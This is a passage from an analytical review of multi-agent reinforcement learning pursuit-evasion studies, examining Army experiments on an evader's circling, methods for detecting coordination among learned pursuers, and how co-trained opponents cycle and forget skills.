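Some geometry helps to explain the low score of the three chasers. Suppose an evader runs at speed v around a circle of radius R, and a slower chaser with speed s always heads straight for it. The chaser ends up on a smaller circle with the same centre and a radius of (s/v)R, where it completes each lap in the same time as the evader. Its heading is a tangent to the small circle, so the line to the evader and the two agents' radii form a right-angled triangle. The distance between the agents is then constant:

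d = R√(1 − s²/v²).

With a speed ratio of 0.8 and a circle of radius 0.52, the distance d between chaser and evader is 0.31, but contact requires a distance of 0.125 or less. The chaser can therefore follow the evader indefinitely without touching it, and two more chasers that obey the same rule will end up in the same place. Chasers in the game have inertia, so this distance is only a rough guide, but the contact counts are consistent with it. The 1,000 episodes had 144 contacts in total, so at least 856 episodes had none.

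Interceptors can escape this trap because they aim ahead of the evader. They still aim at the wrong place when the evader circles, because they assume it will move in a straight line, which puts every predicted meeting point outside the circle.

The circling meets the broad definition of emergence, and also part of Terry's, since the same evader took a much wider path against other opponents. It is not very surprising, though, because a fast evader in a closed space could hardly find a simpler escape from slower pursuers that always head straight for it. The geometry doesn't explain the size of the circle. Any radius above about 0.21 would keep the pursuers out of reach, a larger one would leave more room, and the penalty near the edge doesn't begin until 0.9 from the centre.

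### Two patterns of circling

The radii of the evader's circles against the scripted teams formed two separate clusters, which Sharma and colleagues interpret as two ways of circling. They suggest that the evader adjusts its radius to evade the pursuers, and conclude that its policy contains multiple strategies for different adversaries.

The data support this only weakly. Both clusters lie between 0.50 and 0.55, so they differ by at most a fortieth of the square's width. More importantly, both appeared against all four scripted teams (though the team with one interceptor looked somewhat different from the rest), so the type of opponent doesn't determine which pattern occurs. The evader also probably can't choose a strategy to suit the opponent. In the published code, it observes the pursuers' positions but not their velocities, and a standard MADDPG policy has no memory of earlier steps.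 If the Army's version works the same way, the evader must respond identically to a chaser and an interceptor in the same position, and its paths differ because the two kinds of pursuer end up in different places.

A more mundane explanation for the two clusters is that the evader sometimes circles clockwise and sometimes anticlockwise. A neural network need not turn equally tightly in both directions, and the starting positions could determine which way the evader circles. The recordings would show whether this explanation is right, but Sharma and colleagues' analysis can't, because it discards the order of events.

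That analysis divides the square into a grid and counts how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the evader spent in each cell. The counts don't record the order of visits, so two evaders that visit the same cells in opposite orders produce identical counts. An evader can't jump between distant cells, though, so a ring-shaped map together with a steady radius makes circling by far the most likely explanation. The missing order matters more for finer questions, such as which way the evader turns or what it does just before a contact.

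Sharma and colleagues tried grids of 5 by 5, 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 cells, which turn each episode into a list of 25, 400 or 10,000 numbers. They compared the 5,000 lists with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the data vary most, and plotted the first three. The coarsest grid separated the teams best, and its first three directions captured over 95% of the variation. On the finer grids, the episodes against the learned pursuers merged with those against one of the scripted teams.

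They call this counter-intuitive because large cells record less detail, but the explanation is fairly simple. A cell in the 5 by 5 grid is 0.4 wide. A circle of radius 0.50 to 0.55 around the centre of the square passes only through the eight cells next to the middle one, whereas the wider path against the learned pursuers also enters the outer sixteen. The coarse grid happens to measure almost exactly the feature that differs. In the finest grid, 1,000 positions leave at least nine tenths of the cells empty. Two episodes that follow nearly the same circle can fill different cells, and the technique treats neighbouring cells as no more alike than cells in opposite corners. The merging must come from the method, because the radii for the learned and scripted teams don't overlap.

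### What the classifiers recognised

The maps for the four scripted teams look so similar that people struggle to tell them apart. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained ten standard classification algorithms to identify the team of pursuers from the evader's position counts, and tested each on episodes it had not been trained on. Accuracy ranged from 96.2% for a decision tree to 98.7% for a small neural network, which made 67 mistakes in 5,000 episodes. Guessing among five equally common teams would be right 20% of the time. Even logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, reached 97.0%, so the differences between teams must be quite regular.

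The classifiers, however, recognise only which pursuers were present, and the side that sent them already knows this. The U.S. Army (2022), in a statement about the research, quotes Sharma as saying that the method may help to catch enemy targets by making it possible to identify and predict their behaviour. For that, the pursuing side needs to know where the evader will go next or what it is trying to reach, and no label in the experiment corresponds to either.

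The choice of labels is defensible as a calibration exercise, since researchers have to try a method on cases where they know the answer before they use it where they don't. Sharma and colleagues also envision an agent using the method to infer an unfamiliar teammate's strategy. Because the evader's policy was frozen, high accuracy shows that the evader's path depended on its opponents.

But high accuracy doesn't imply that a policy has several strategies, let alone intentions. A one-line script that turns away from the nearest pursuer would also trace different paths against different teams, and a classifier could probably learn to tell those paths apart. The classifiers also used complete episodes of 1,000 steps, by which time the chase is over. A pursuer would need the classification after a few dozen steps, and Sharma and colleagues report no accuracy for shorter observations.

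Other researchers have looked for behaviours without labelling them in advance. *Emergent behaviors in multiagent pursuit evasion games* studies two learning pursuers on a grid and identifies and counts their cooperative behaviours using K-means clustering, which groups similar examples together. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) combines methods from animal behaviour research with analysis of the network's internal activity, in a simulated world where agents forage under threat from predators. It reports that agents can act as though they were planning even without a separate planning component. Evidence of this kind would show what an evader is doing much more directly than a map of where it has been.

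### Did the training opponents really never bring it out?

Sharma and colleagues' main conclusion is that a trained policy may contain effective behaviours that appear only when conditions differ from those in training. If so, testing a system against its usual opponents could miss much of what it can do.

A policy of this kind is a fixed function from observations to accelerations, so in one sense it has a response to every possible situation, including those it never met. The more interesting claim is that the response was effective even though the training opponents never required it. The experiment leaves room for doubt about whether the response was effective and whether the training opponents really never required it.

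Sharma and colleagues compared the tight circling with the evader's behaviour against the final version of the learned pursuers. During training, however, the evader had also met every earlier version, starting with pursuers that had learned nothing. Some of these may well have run straight at it, much as a chaser does. The evader could have learned to circle in response to them and kept the habit after the pursuers improved and stopped provoking it. Running the evader against saved copies of its old opponents would have tested this. Either way, someone who watched only the final pairing would never have seen the tight circle.

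The scripted teams made few contacts, but they might have done just as badly against any fast evader that kept moving, so it is unclear whether the circling was effective. The experiment has no second evader for comparison, such as one that moves at random or follows a script. The scripted pursuers were also both unfamiliar and much weaker, so the experiment changed two things at once. Bono, Madan and colleagues, who ask whether a mismatch between training and testing can sometimes improve an agent's performance, avoid part of this problem by adding a measured amount of noise to the way the environment responds. A comparable experiment here would change the pursuers' style gradually and keep their strength about the same.

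All the results come from a single trained model. One example is enough to show what a policy *may* contain, and 5,000 test episodes describe this evader quite precisely, but they don't show how common such evaders are. Separately trained evaders probably vary. Sharma and colleagues cite a companion study by Fernandez, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) as evidence that teams trained separately under identical conditions behave in a variety of ways. A second training run might have produced an evader that zigzags, or one that fails against interceptors. Some recent work on unfamiliar conditions is far larger. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared more than 100 training sequences across more than 250 test environments that differed from the training ones.

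The test episodes were also 40 times as long as the training episodes, which complicates the results. In the published version of the game, each step lasts 0.1 time units, so an evader at full speed needs about 25 steps to lap the tight circle. Training would have ended just as it completed the first lap, while a test episode leaves room for 40. The agents may therefore settle into the circle once play continues past the point where training always stopped. This can't explain the contrast between learned and scripted pursuers, because all five teams played episodes of the same length. But the averages mostly describe play beyond that point. Only the first 25 steps resemble training, and they make up 2.5% of each episode, so it would help to have separate results for them.

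The contact counts have a similar problem, since they include repeated touches. The learned team's 99.7 contacts per episode could be a hundred separate catches or a few long ones. The ranking would probably stay the same if each catch were counted once, because the gap is so large. Even if each of the learned team's catches had lasted ten steps and each of the interceptors' only one, the learned team would have made about 9,970 catches and the interceptors 1,377. If the task is to keep track of a target, as in the Army's example of ground robots following another robot, staying close should count.

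The Army's learned pursuers faced only the evader they had trained with, so some of their lead over the interceptors may come from adapting to that evader's behavior. *Pursuit-Evasion for Car-like Robots with Sensor Constraints* (2024) notes that a mediocre pursuer can score deceptively high after training against a poor evader. That project saved a copy of each agent every 250 episodes and tested each copy against 64 randomly chosen opponents.

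The evader's policy was frozen during the tests, so it was applying what it had learned in one set of situations to another, which is generalisation rather than new learning. Sharma and colleagues' description of the evader as "adjusting" its radius can obscure this. Generalisation is valuable because a machine in the field may have no chance to retrain, but the novelty here was mild, since the square, the rules and the number of pursuers stayed the same. Fernandez and colleagues warn in their Army survey that current reinforcement learning may not be mature enough for human-like adaptability in novel situations. One evader that held off weaker opponents gives little reason to revise that judgement.

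### Searching for behaviours on purpose

The 2022 experiment is part of a series and uses the same settings as earlier Army papers. These include *Emergent Reinforcement Learning Behaviors through Novel Testing Conditions* (2021) by Zaroukian, Basak and colleagues, whose title describes the same basic approach of training agents in one setting and watching them in another. Sharma and colleagues call for more data to confirm their findings and for tests with other learning algorithms in realistic Army scenarios. The U.S. Army made a bolder statement, describing the work as designed for battlefield settings, and announced plans to validate the method in a real Army environment.

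Another companion study specified part of the behaviour in advance. In *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) trained eight simulated marines to fight eight others in the video game StarCraft II. On the original map, the agents mostly learned to attack head-on, a behaviour that nobody had specified and that was of little use to the Army. The researchers wanted an envelopment, a manoeuvre from Army doctrine in which one group holds the enemy's attention while another goes round to the side. They added obstacles and a second starting area, and in one version a script moved both groups into position before learning took over. Combining doctrine with learning worked better than learning alone.

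Terry's thesis addresses the opposite need, which is to find out everything that training might produce. Write ξ for a complete set of policies, one for each agent, and L(ξ) for how well they perform. The aim is to collect many different ξ for which

E[L(ξ)] > m,

where E is the average over episodes and m is a threshold that excludes incompetent play. To do this, Terry first tried 150 to 400 combinations of training settings in each environment and selected the best 16. The next step was to train ten times with each combination, giving 160 runs. Every set of policies that passed the threshold then played five recorded episodes, and people watched the videos and sorted the behaviours by eye.

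The thesis's abstract gives more than a hundred behaviours in 12 environments, but the listed counts add up to 86. Of these, 63 come from four versions of one game, in which a row of pistons rolls a ball across the screen. The same behaviour may appear in more than one version. Only two come from a grid-based pursuit game, in which the pursuers learn and the evaders move randomly.

The result on training settings is more important for the Army experiment, whose evader came from one combination of settings and one run. Repeated training with a single combination usually found only a small share of the behaviours that the full search uncovered. Among the environments with more than two known behaviours, a single combination found them all in just one case. Terry argues that this casts doubt on scientific claims based on one combination, and names influential simulations of tax policy and of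 schooling fish as examples.

Sorting videos by eye is subjective, and Terry acknowledges that the thresholds were arbitrary. Choosing a threshold would be harder still in a chase, because the Army's evader would pass almost any threshold against three chasers but might fail the same one against the learned pursuers. L would therefore have to specify the opponents. A thorough search would vary both the training, as Terry does to find different policies, and the opponents, as the Army does to find different behaviours in one policy.

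Evolutionary algorithms offer a more efficient way to search than repeated training. Novelty search favours candidates that behave differently from those already found. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) explains that each discovery changes what counts as new and pushes the search towards less explored behaviour. Novelty alone can reward useless behaviour, so quality-diversity methods also require good performance. They use local competition, which compares each candidate mainly with others that behave similarly. Many of these methods need a grid of behaviours with limits fixed in advance, but *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) removes this requirement.

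In the pursuit game, such a search could group evaders by the radius of their paths, score them by the number of contacts they avoid, and keep the best one found for each radius. The results would show whether a circle of radius 0.5 has some advantage against chasers and interceptors, or whether one training run happened to settle there.

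## Telling coordination apart from individual skill

The three learned pursuers that made 99,700 contacts in Sharma and colleagues' tests shared a reward and earned a lot of it, but neither fact shows that they coordinated. Agents that share a reward cooperate, in the sense that their goals agree, but they coordinate only if one agent's actions depend on a teammate's. Fernandez and colleagues treat coordination as measurable and cooperation as inferred, and they observe that researchers often call a group coordinated merely because it did well. The distinction matters to them in practice because agents that simply act optimally in one task could suffer catastrophic losses on a battlefield if the mission changes.

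Suppose that three pursuers each train alone with the evader, become good at cutting it off, and are then put together in the same square. They start in different places, so they approach from different sides. The evader flees from the nearest one, runs towards another, and soon has a pursuer on every side. An observer would call this an encirclement. Yet each pursuer would have moved in exactly the same way without the other two if the evader had followed the same path. They would even tend to move alike, as pursuers of the same evader do.

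To detect coordination, one therefore has to compare what a pursuer does with what it would have done if its teammates had been elsewhere. Write its policy as μ(own state, evader, teammates). The pursuer coordinates if there are two arrangements of its teammates, m and m′, for which

μ(own state, evader, m) ≠ μ(own state, evader, m′).

The solo hunters never meet this condition. Barton and colleagues' spring-linked pursuers meet it almost everywhere, but they earned far less than a learned team. Success and coordination can therefore each occur without the other.

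### A pendulum in place of a teammate

Barton and colleagues tested whether learned pursuers coordinate in the three-against-one game. They trained an evader with MADDPG in three conditions: against pursuers that also learned with MADDPG, against chasers, and against Spring pursuers. In each condition, they trained for 100,000 episodes of 25 steps, then stopped all learning and recorded ten episodes of 2,000 steps.

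| Pursuers | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Influence of one pursuer on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 1.85 | 0.66 | indistinguishable from zero |
| Spring | 4.29 | 0.92 | strong |
| Learned | 13.70 | 2.57 | barely above Chaser |

It is unclear why the paper labels these rewards as log-scaled. If they were natural logarithms, the learned team would have earned about 12,000 times as much as the Spring team, but the text reports an advantage of roughly one order of magnitude. The teams rank the same whether or not the rewards are log-scaled.

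To measure influence, Barton and colleagues borrowed convergent cross mapping from ecology, where George Sugihara and colleagues had introduced it in 2012 to find causal links between variables recorded over time. The method rests on a slightly counter-intuitive idea. If pursuer X influences pursuer Y, then Y's path contains traces of X, so one should be able to work out where X was by looking only at Y. In outline, the calculation goes like this:

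1. Describe each moment t by a short stretch of Y's history, (Yₜ, Yₜ₋ₖ, Yₜ₋₂ₖ, …), where k is a fixed delay.
2. Search the rest of the recording for the moments when Y's recent history looked most similar.
3. Look up X's position at those moments and average the results, giving the closest matches the most weight. This is the estimate of Xₜ.
4. Do the same for many moments and correlate the estimates with X's true positions.
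5. Repeat with longer and longer stretches of the recording. If X really influences Y, the matches get closer as the record grows, and the correlation rises and levels off. This is the convergence in the method's name.

Applied directly, this method would wrongly detect coordination between the solo hunters. Both X and Y follow the evader, so Y's path shows roughly where the evader was, and hence roughly where X was, even if X and Y ignore each other. Barton and colleagues therefore replaced one pursuer's behaviour at test time with the motion of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), which swings irregularly and doesn't respond to the evader. Any trace of the pendulum in the other pursuers' paths should then come from their reactions to it.

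As expected, the Spring team showed a strong trace of coordination and the chasers showed none. The learned team's score was so close to the chasers' that Barton and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from the difference. They concluded that good performance doesn't guarantee coordination, even with an algorithm whose critics receive every agent's actions as input.

The pendulum-driven pursuer could still influence the other pursuers indirectly, because the evader sees it and may dodge it, and the others follow the evader. The chasers' score suggests that this effect is weak, since it would have raised their score too. But the learned pursuers faced a different evader, so the effect could still account for their small lead over the chasers.

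The test seems more likely to make the opposite error and miss real coordination. A learned pursuer might adjust to a teammate that is closing in on the evader but ignore one that is moving aimlessly. Spring pursuers react to a teammate whatever it is doing, so their high score doesn't show that the test would detect more selective teamwork. The result is good evidence against constant mutual adjustment, but weaker evidence against coordination at the decisive moments of a chase.

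Some of the same researchers soon proposed using the measure to train agents. In *Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces*, Barton, Waytowich and Asher (2018) suggest adding the cross-mapping score to the reward or the training loss, with an adjustable target for how much the agents should coordinate. They report no experiment, but they expect a very low target to produce agents that do well at a partner's expense, and a very high one to produce agents that react to each other endlessly and neglect the evader.

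### Showing a pursuer a false teammate

The Army group's later method compares m and m′ directly. *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination* (Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher, 2024) describes the method and summarises two earlier studies that used it. The researchers take a trained pursuer and a recorded moment of play, shift one teammate's position in the pursuer's observation, and compute what the pursuer would have done. They describe this as making the agent "hallucinate" its teammate's position. The rest of the observation, including the evader's position, stays the same, so a change in the pursuer's action cannot come from the evader.

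In the 2019 study of the three-against-one game, the shifts came from the distances between agents in normal play, at five points from the 30th to the 70th percentile. The researchers applied each shift horizontally, vertically and in both directions at once. With two teammates, that makes 30 altered observations for each pursuer at each time step. They discarded any that placed the teammate outside the square, converted the pursuer's accelerations to velocities, and calculated

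change = 100 × (v − v′) / v

for the horizontal and vertical parts separately, where v is the velocity with the true observation and v′ the velocity with the false one. They averaged the two parts, and then took the median over all time steps.

The pursuers' velocities changed with the false positions, and the researchers drew a diagram comparing how strongly the two pursuers in each pair influenced each other. A 2021 study applied the method to two reconnaissance agents that try to reach a goal area before a turret can hit them. In that study, the false positions differed from the true ones by −0.3 to 0.3, up to 15% of the arena's width.

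The size of these changes is hard to interpret. Dividing by v produces very large values when a pursuer's velocity passes through zero, so the researchers removed outliers. Averaging the horizontal and vertical changes can also hide a reaction. If a false position changes a pursuer's velocity from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.9), the horizontal change is 50% and the vertical change is −50%, so the average is zero, although the pursuer's heading has turned by 29 degrees. There is also no natural threshold for coordination. A neural network with random weights would also react to a shifted input, so a reaction can only be interpreted by comparing it with a baseline, such as an untrained network's reaction.

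The two sets of results can both be right, although they appear to conflict. Perturbation detects any reaction at a single moment, however small. Cross mapping detects a reaction only if its effect can be recovered from the pursuer's path, and the evader's much stronger influence on that path could easily mask it. The false teammate also appears where a working teammate might be, unlike one that swings like a pendulum, so a selective pursuer has more reason to respond to it. The studies may also have used teams from different training runs, which may not have learned the same habits.

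Most plausibly, the learned pursuers reacted somewhat to their teammates but succeeded mostly through individual skill. Neither method can confirm this, because neither measures whether these reactions helped catch the evader.

### Ambushes, splitting up and flanking

Many researchers judge coordination by what they see in recordings. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, de Souza, Newbury and colleagues (2021) trained up to eight pursuers to catch a faster, scripted evader in a circular arena, and described three tactics. Three pursuers tended to "split up" into two groups, push the evader against the wall and block its escape on both sides. Eight pursuers tended to "ambush" it by forming a circle and closing in. When pursuers could also vary their speed, they often resorted to "stalking", slowing down near the evader and waiting for an opening.

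The names suggest planning, but the solo hunters could produce similar pictures. The reward also complicates the claim that these tactics emerged. At every step before a capture, each pursuer paid a penalty for its distance from the evader and another for the team's formation:

q = (1/n) Σ (d̂₀ · d̂ᵢ + 1),

where d̂ᵢ points from pursuer i to the evader and pursuer 0 is the closest one. A lower q is better. A teammate on the same side as the closest pursuer adds 2 to the sum, one 120 degrees round the evader adds 0.5, and one directly opposite adds nothing. With three pursuers, the best formation therefore has the closest one on one side and both teammates on the other, which is a fair description of splitting up. Training rewarded something very like the tactic that the paper lists as emergent.

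de Souza and colleagues also trained pursuers without the formation penalty, and they caught the evader only slightly less often, though they took longer. So the penalty wasn't essential for success. To find out whether splitting up was the pursuers' own discovery, one would have to check how often those pursuers still did it.

*Emergent behaviors in multiagent pursuit evasion games*, a 2025 grid study by Sihan Xu and Zhaohui Dang, is more systematic. It defines six basic pursuit actions in advance, including "flank" and "engage", and sorts behaviours with a clustering algorithm. Other researchers can therefore repeat the count, which they can't do with one person's impression of a video. But a category such as flanking describes where a pursuer goes, not why. One pursuer may engage while the other flanks only because each responds to the evader from a different position. Clustering can show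 that two actions tend to occur together, but researchers still have to move a teammate to find out whether either action depends on the other.

### Pursuers that cannot see their teammates

A more direct way to learn whether teammates matter is to hide them. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020), in *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, did this in a modified version of the 2017 game. The plane wraps round at its edges, so the pursuers can't trap the evader against a wall, and all agents can change velocity instantly. The evader follows a script. It chooses the heading θ that minimises

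U(θ) = Σ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ),

where rᵢ is the distance to pursuer i and θᵢ its direction. In practice the evader runs for the gaps between pursuers and gives the nearest ones the most weight.

Three pursuers that could observe each other learned with DDPG, each with its own network. They started faster than the evader and gradually slowed to 60% of its speed, so that a straight chase stopped working. The comparison teams were pursuers that learned the same way but could not observe their teammates, and a scripted "pincer" team that tried to surround the evader. As the pursuers slowed, both comparison teams did worse than the pursuers that could observe each other.

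This is better evidence of useful coordination than the Army's experiments provide, because it links information about teammates to catching the evader. But it doesn't show how the pursuers used that information. The evader's script depends on where all the pursuers are, so a pursuer that sees its teammates can predict the evader's next move more accurately. Its actions then depend on its teammates, which meets the definition of coordination, but it may still be hunting alone and using what it sees of them only to predict the evader.

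Grupen and colleagues favour the richer explanation that the pursuers communicate implicitly, each adjusting its movements to its teammates', as wolves and dolphins appear to do when they hunt. In the recordings, pursuers shifted slightly when a teammate moved and sometimes backed away from the evader to keep the formation intact. Grupen and colleagues call this evidence qualitative. They also argue from the pincer team's failure that encirclement isn't enough without some exchange of information. That conclusion is too strong, because the team used only one scripted encirclement, which may have been a poor one.

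Grupen, Lee and Selman's next paper, *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021), measures this exchange and reports that the learned pursuers passed more information to one another than the comparison teams did. Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which includes this work, gives a figure of up to 0.375 bits per time step, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The amount rose as the pursuers became slower relative to the evader, while it stayed constant for the other strategies. This pattern is more persuasive than the figure itself because influence increased when the task required more teamwork. But a slower team also has to follow the evader differently, so attributing the whole increase to signalling would require excluding the evader's effect on both pursuers from the calculation.

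The thesis also describes a way to measure how much agents rely on their teammates. Each policy first estimates quantities that people can understand, such as a teammate's position or orientation, and then chooses its action based on those estimates. An experimenter can overwrite one estimate and see how far the team's reward falls. In Grupen's cooperative tasks, this method distinguished policies that coordinated from policies that acted independently, and showed that the coordinating agents relied heavily on each other's orientation. It also identified "lazy" agents, which contribute little while their teammates earn the shared reward. Such agents could easily go unnoticed in a pursuit game where the pursuers share a reward.

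### Fixed habits and live reactions

Teammates can also complement each other perfectly without reacting to one another. For example, one pursuer might learn always to pass the evader on the left while another learns always to pass it on the right. Each habit makes sense only because of the other, so the pursuers depend on each other during training, but in play neither would change course if its partner disappeared.

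*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case. Four agents each chose an action and predicted the others' actions, and all received a reward for accurate predictions. Agents that observed their neighbours' previous actions scored 9.6 to 10.0. Agents that observed nothing still scored 8.9 to 9.2, because each agent had settled into habits that the others had learned to expect. When the researchers replaced two of the four with agents that followed fixed rules, scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8, with or without observations.

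The networks could do better than the shortcut. When new agents trained from the start with two partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point, no fixed habit could work. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycle and predict what came next.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, developed measures to tell such arrangements apart. The measures use mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits that knowing X tells one about Y. A bar adds a condition: I(X; Y | Z) counts only what X adds for someone who already knows Z. For the coupling between two agents' actions at the same moment, they compute

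AA = I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ),

where A stands for an agent's action and O for its observation. Suppose two agents go left or right with equal probability, nothing they observe favours either side, and they always choose opposite sides. One agent's choice then reveals the other's completely, so AA is one bit. A high value can reflect sensible role-sharing or a rigid habit.

The second measure looks for influence over time:

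DAI = (1/T) Σₜ I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ),

where τ is everything an agent has observed and done before time t, and T is the length of the episode. It is above zero if agent i's past helps to predict agent j's present action better than j's own past does. Unlike AA, it has a direction, so i may influence j without j influencing i.

The researchers trained agents with and without memory on 37 scenarios from seven sets of cooperative games, using MAPPO and a variant with independent critics. The table gives the number of scenarios in each set that met their criteria.

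| Games | Scenarios | Same-moment coupling | Influence over time | Memory improves score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX battles, original maps | 9 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| SMAX battles, newer maps | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| MaBrax (one robot, several controllers) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Hanabi (card game) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overcooked (kitchen), original | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Overcooked, newer version | 11 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
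| All | 37 | 24 | 30 | 16 |

Twenty scenarios showed both kinds of dependence, ten showed only influence over time, four showed only same-moment coupling, and three showed neither. The researchers counted a value if it exceeded the average from recordings in which they had shuffled each agent's actions, which can happen fairly often by chance alone. They also took the highest value from any agent under any of the training methods. Because these criteria were lenient, the findings that dependence was absent are more reliable than the findings that it was present.

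The particle tasks did better than every other set, with all three meeting every criterion. They come from the same collection of small worlds as the Army's chase but don't include the chase itself. All three are purely cooperative. In one, a speaker that can't move tells a listener where to go. In another, each of two agents knows the other's goal and can send messages. In the third, agents must spread out to cover all the landmarks.

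The good result doesn't carry over to the chase. Tessera and colleagues found that the form of coordination depended mainly on what the agents could observe. Influence over time was strongest where the listener had to rely on a narrow message channel, and low where a rich channel gave both agents the goal information at every step. In the chase, every pursuer always sees all positions, which is closer to the second case.

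The measures would also need to change for the Army's pursuers. MADDPG's actors are deterministic, so a pursuer's observation fully determines its action, and knowing a teammate's action adds no information. AA is therefore zero even for a pursuer that reacts strongly to every teammate it sees. AA detects only coupling that observations don't explain, but in a game where pursuers can see all their teammates, most useful coordination would pass through the observations.

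### Searching for failures of coordination

Researchers can also look for moments when teamwork breaks down. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a coordination failure as a failure caused by the agents' incompatible choices, not by any single agent's inability to act well. Before running the simulation, the paper's method, DisQ, searches for starting positions likely to produce such failures.

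It relies on agents that estimate their own future reward. If all of them receive the same reward, their estimates should agree. When one agent expects 100 and another expects 20 from the same situation, at least one of them is wrong about what the team is going to do. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents,

D(s) = Σ |Qᵢ(s) − Qⱼ(s)|,

where Qᵢ(s) is the highest return that agent i expects from state s. It runs the simulation only if D(s) exceeds a threshold, normally set so that about one starting position in ten qualifies.

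The researchers counted an episode as a failure if its reward fell within the lowest 5% of rewards from randomly chosen starts. In the speaker-and-listener task with separately trained agents, an evolutionary search produced failures in 22.7% of its episodes with DisQ and 10.8% without it. DisQ didn't always help. It made no practical difference in a game with a knight, a wizard and zombies, and adding it to random testing lowered the failure rate from 5.0% to 3.4% in the landmark task with three centrally trained agents.

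Gross and colleagues acknowledge that low reward can result from either a coordination failure or one agent's poor play, so they checked for visible signs of miscoordination. With two separately trained agents in the landmark task, collisions occurred in 47.6% of failed episodes and 21.7% of the others. Collisions were clearly associated with failure, but more than half of the failed episodes had none.

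The method doesn't transfer directly to MADDPG, whose critics evaluate all agents' actions together. Gross and colleagues suggest comparing the critics' estimates for the same set of actions. This would probably reveal little about teamwork in the Army's game, because the three pursuers' critics receive the same inputs and learn from the same rewards. Any differences between their estimates would reflect training errors more than the pursuers' conflicting expectations of one another.

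### What a convincing demonstration needs

An experimenter who believes that pursuers split up should first state what behavior this predicts. For example, if a teammate moves from the evader's left to its right, the pursuer should shift towards the left. The experimenter can then replay the evader's recorded path and change only the teammate, so that the teammate cannot affect the pursuer by changing the evader's path. A competent pursuer from another training run would be a better substitute teammate than a pendulum, because it gives the others a reason to react. Chasers should not react in this test, and Spring pursuers should react strongly. Testing an untrained network would show how much reaction to expect from random weights.

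The reaction must also help the team. One way to check is to show each trained pursuer its teammates' positions from a different episode, which look normal but carry no current information, and count how many fewer contacts the team makes. This drop measures how far the team relies on seeing its teammates. Comparing the original team with a second one, trained for just as long without seeing teammates' positions, shows how many contacts the information adds. That number may be smaller than the drop, because a team can learn to rely on information it could have done without.

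Both tests need several independently trained teams, and some trials should include unfamiliar partners. When a new teammate goes to the same side as a pursuer, a pursuer that reacts will move to the other side, whereas one with a fixed habit will stay. In the Army's game, a single skilled pursuer can earn the reward for all three, so success would be more informative in a task that no agent can do alone, such as two drones carrying a net between them.

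## How pursuers and evaders adapt to each other

Coordination is a matter between teammates. Between opponents, researchers more often speak of adaptation, and they use the word for three different things.

Adaptation usually means learning during training. The evader's network changes until it can escape the pursuers, and the pursuers' networks then change until they can catch it again. Adaptation can also mean that a fixed policy behaves differently against a new opponent without learning anything, as the frozen Army evader did when it circled more tightly against scripted pursuers. An agent could also keep learning during play, by updating its network in the middle of a chase or between chases.

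A policy with memory can act on what the opponent has just done, which comes close to learning during play without changing its network. The drones in *AgilePE* receive the opponent's last ten relative positions, but these cover only about a sixth of a second, which is hardly enough to reveal a habit. Learning during play would help against an enemy who changes tactics halfway through a mission, but the Army experiments and the newer drone studies don't test it because they freeze the networks before testing.

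### Cycling and forgetting

Two sides that learn together can keep changing without getting any better. Suppose a pursuer can intercept, chase, or wait on the path of a circling evader until it comes round. The evader can run straight, double back or circle. The table gives invented probabilities of a catch:

| | Evader runs straight | Evader doubles back | Evader circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuer intercepts | 90% | 10% | 50% |
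| Pursuer chases | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Pursuer waits | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If the pursuer starts by intercepting, the evader does best to double back. The pursuer's best reply is to chase, so the evader learns to circle. The pursuer then learns to wait, the evader goes back to running straight, and the pursuer returns to intercepting. Each change helps against the current opponent, but both sides end up where they started. DeepMind (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the same problem in AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II.

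The pursuer also forgets old skills as it learns new ones. By the time it has learned to wait, it catches only 10% of the evaders that run straight, down from 90%. A neural network stores all its skills in the same weights, so once no evader runs straight, further training can overwrite the skill of intercepting one. A network can lose an old skill without a cycle of tactics, even in a game with one best tactic.

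At equilibrium in this example, each side picks among its three tactics at random with equal probability. The pursuer then catches the evader half the time, whatever the evader does, and neither side can gain by changing strategy.

*AgilePE* shows something similar in simulated drones. One drone tries to keep another within 3 metres and inside a 60-degree field of view, and each trains only against the other's latest version. The researchers tested pursuers from different stages of training against one evader saved after 10,000 updates. The pursuer saved at that same point kept this evader in view 73% of the time in one training run and 71% in another. By the end of training, after about 30,000 updates, those figures had fallen to 54% and 43%. The evader got worse too. A scripted pursuer kept it in view 4% of the time early in training and 12% at the end, slightly more than before this training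 began.

Testing only the current pursuer against the current evader would not have revealed any of this. The final pursuers kept their final evaders in view 91% and 79% of the time, up from 16% at the start, which looks like steady progress by the pursuer.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

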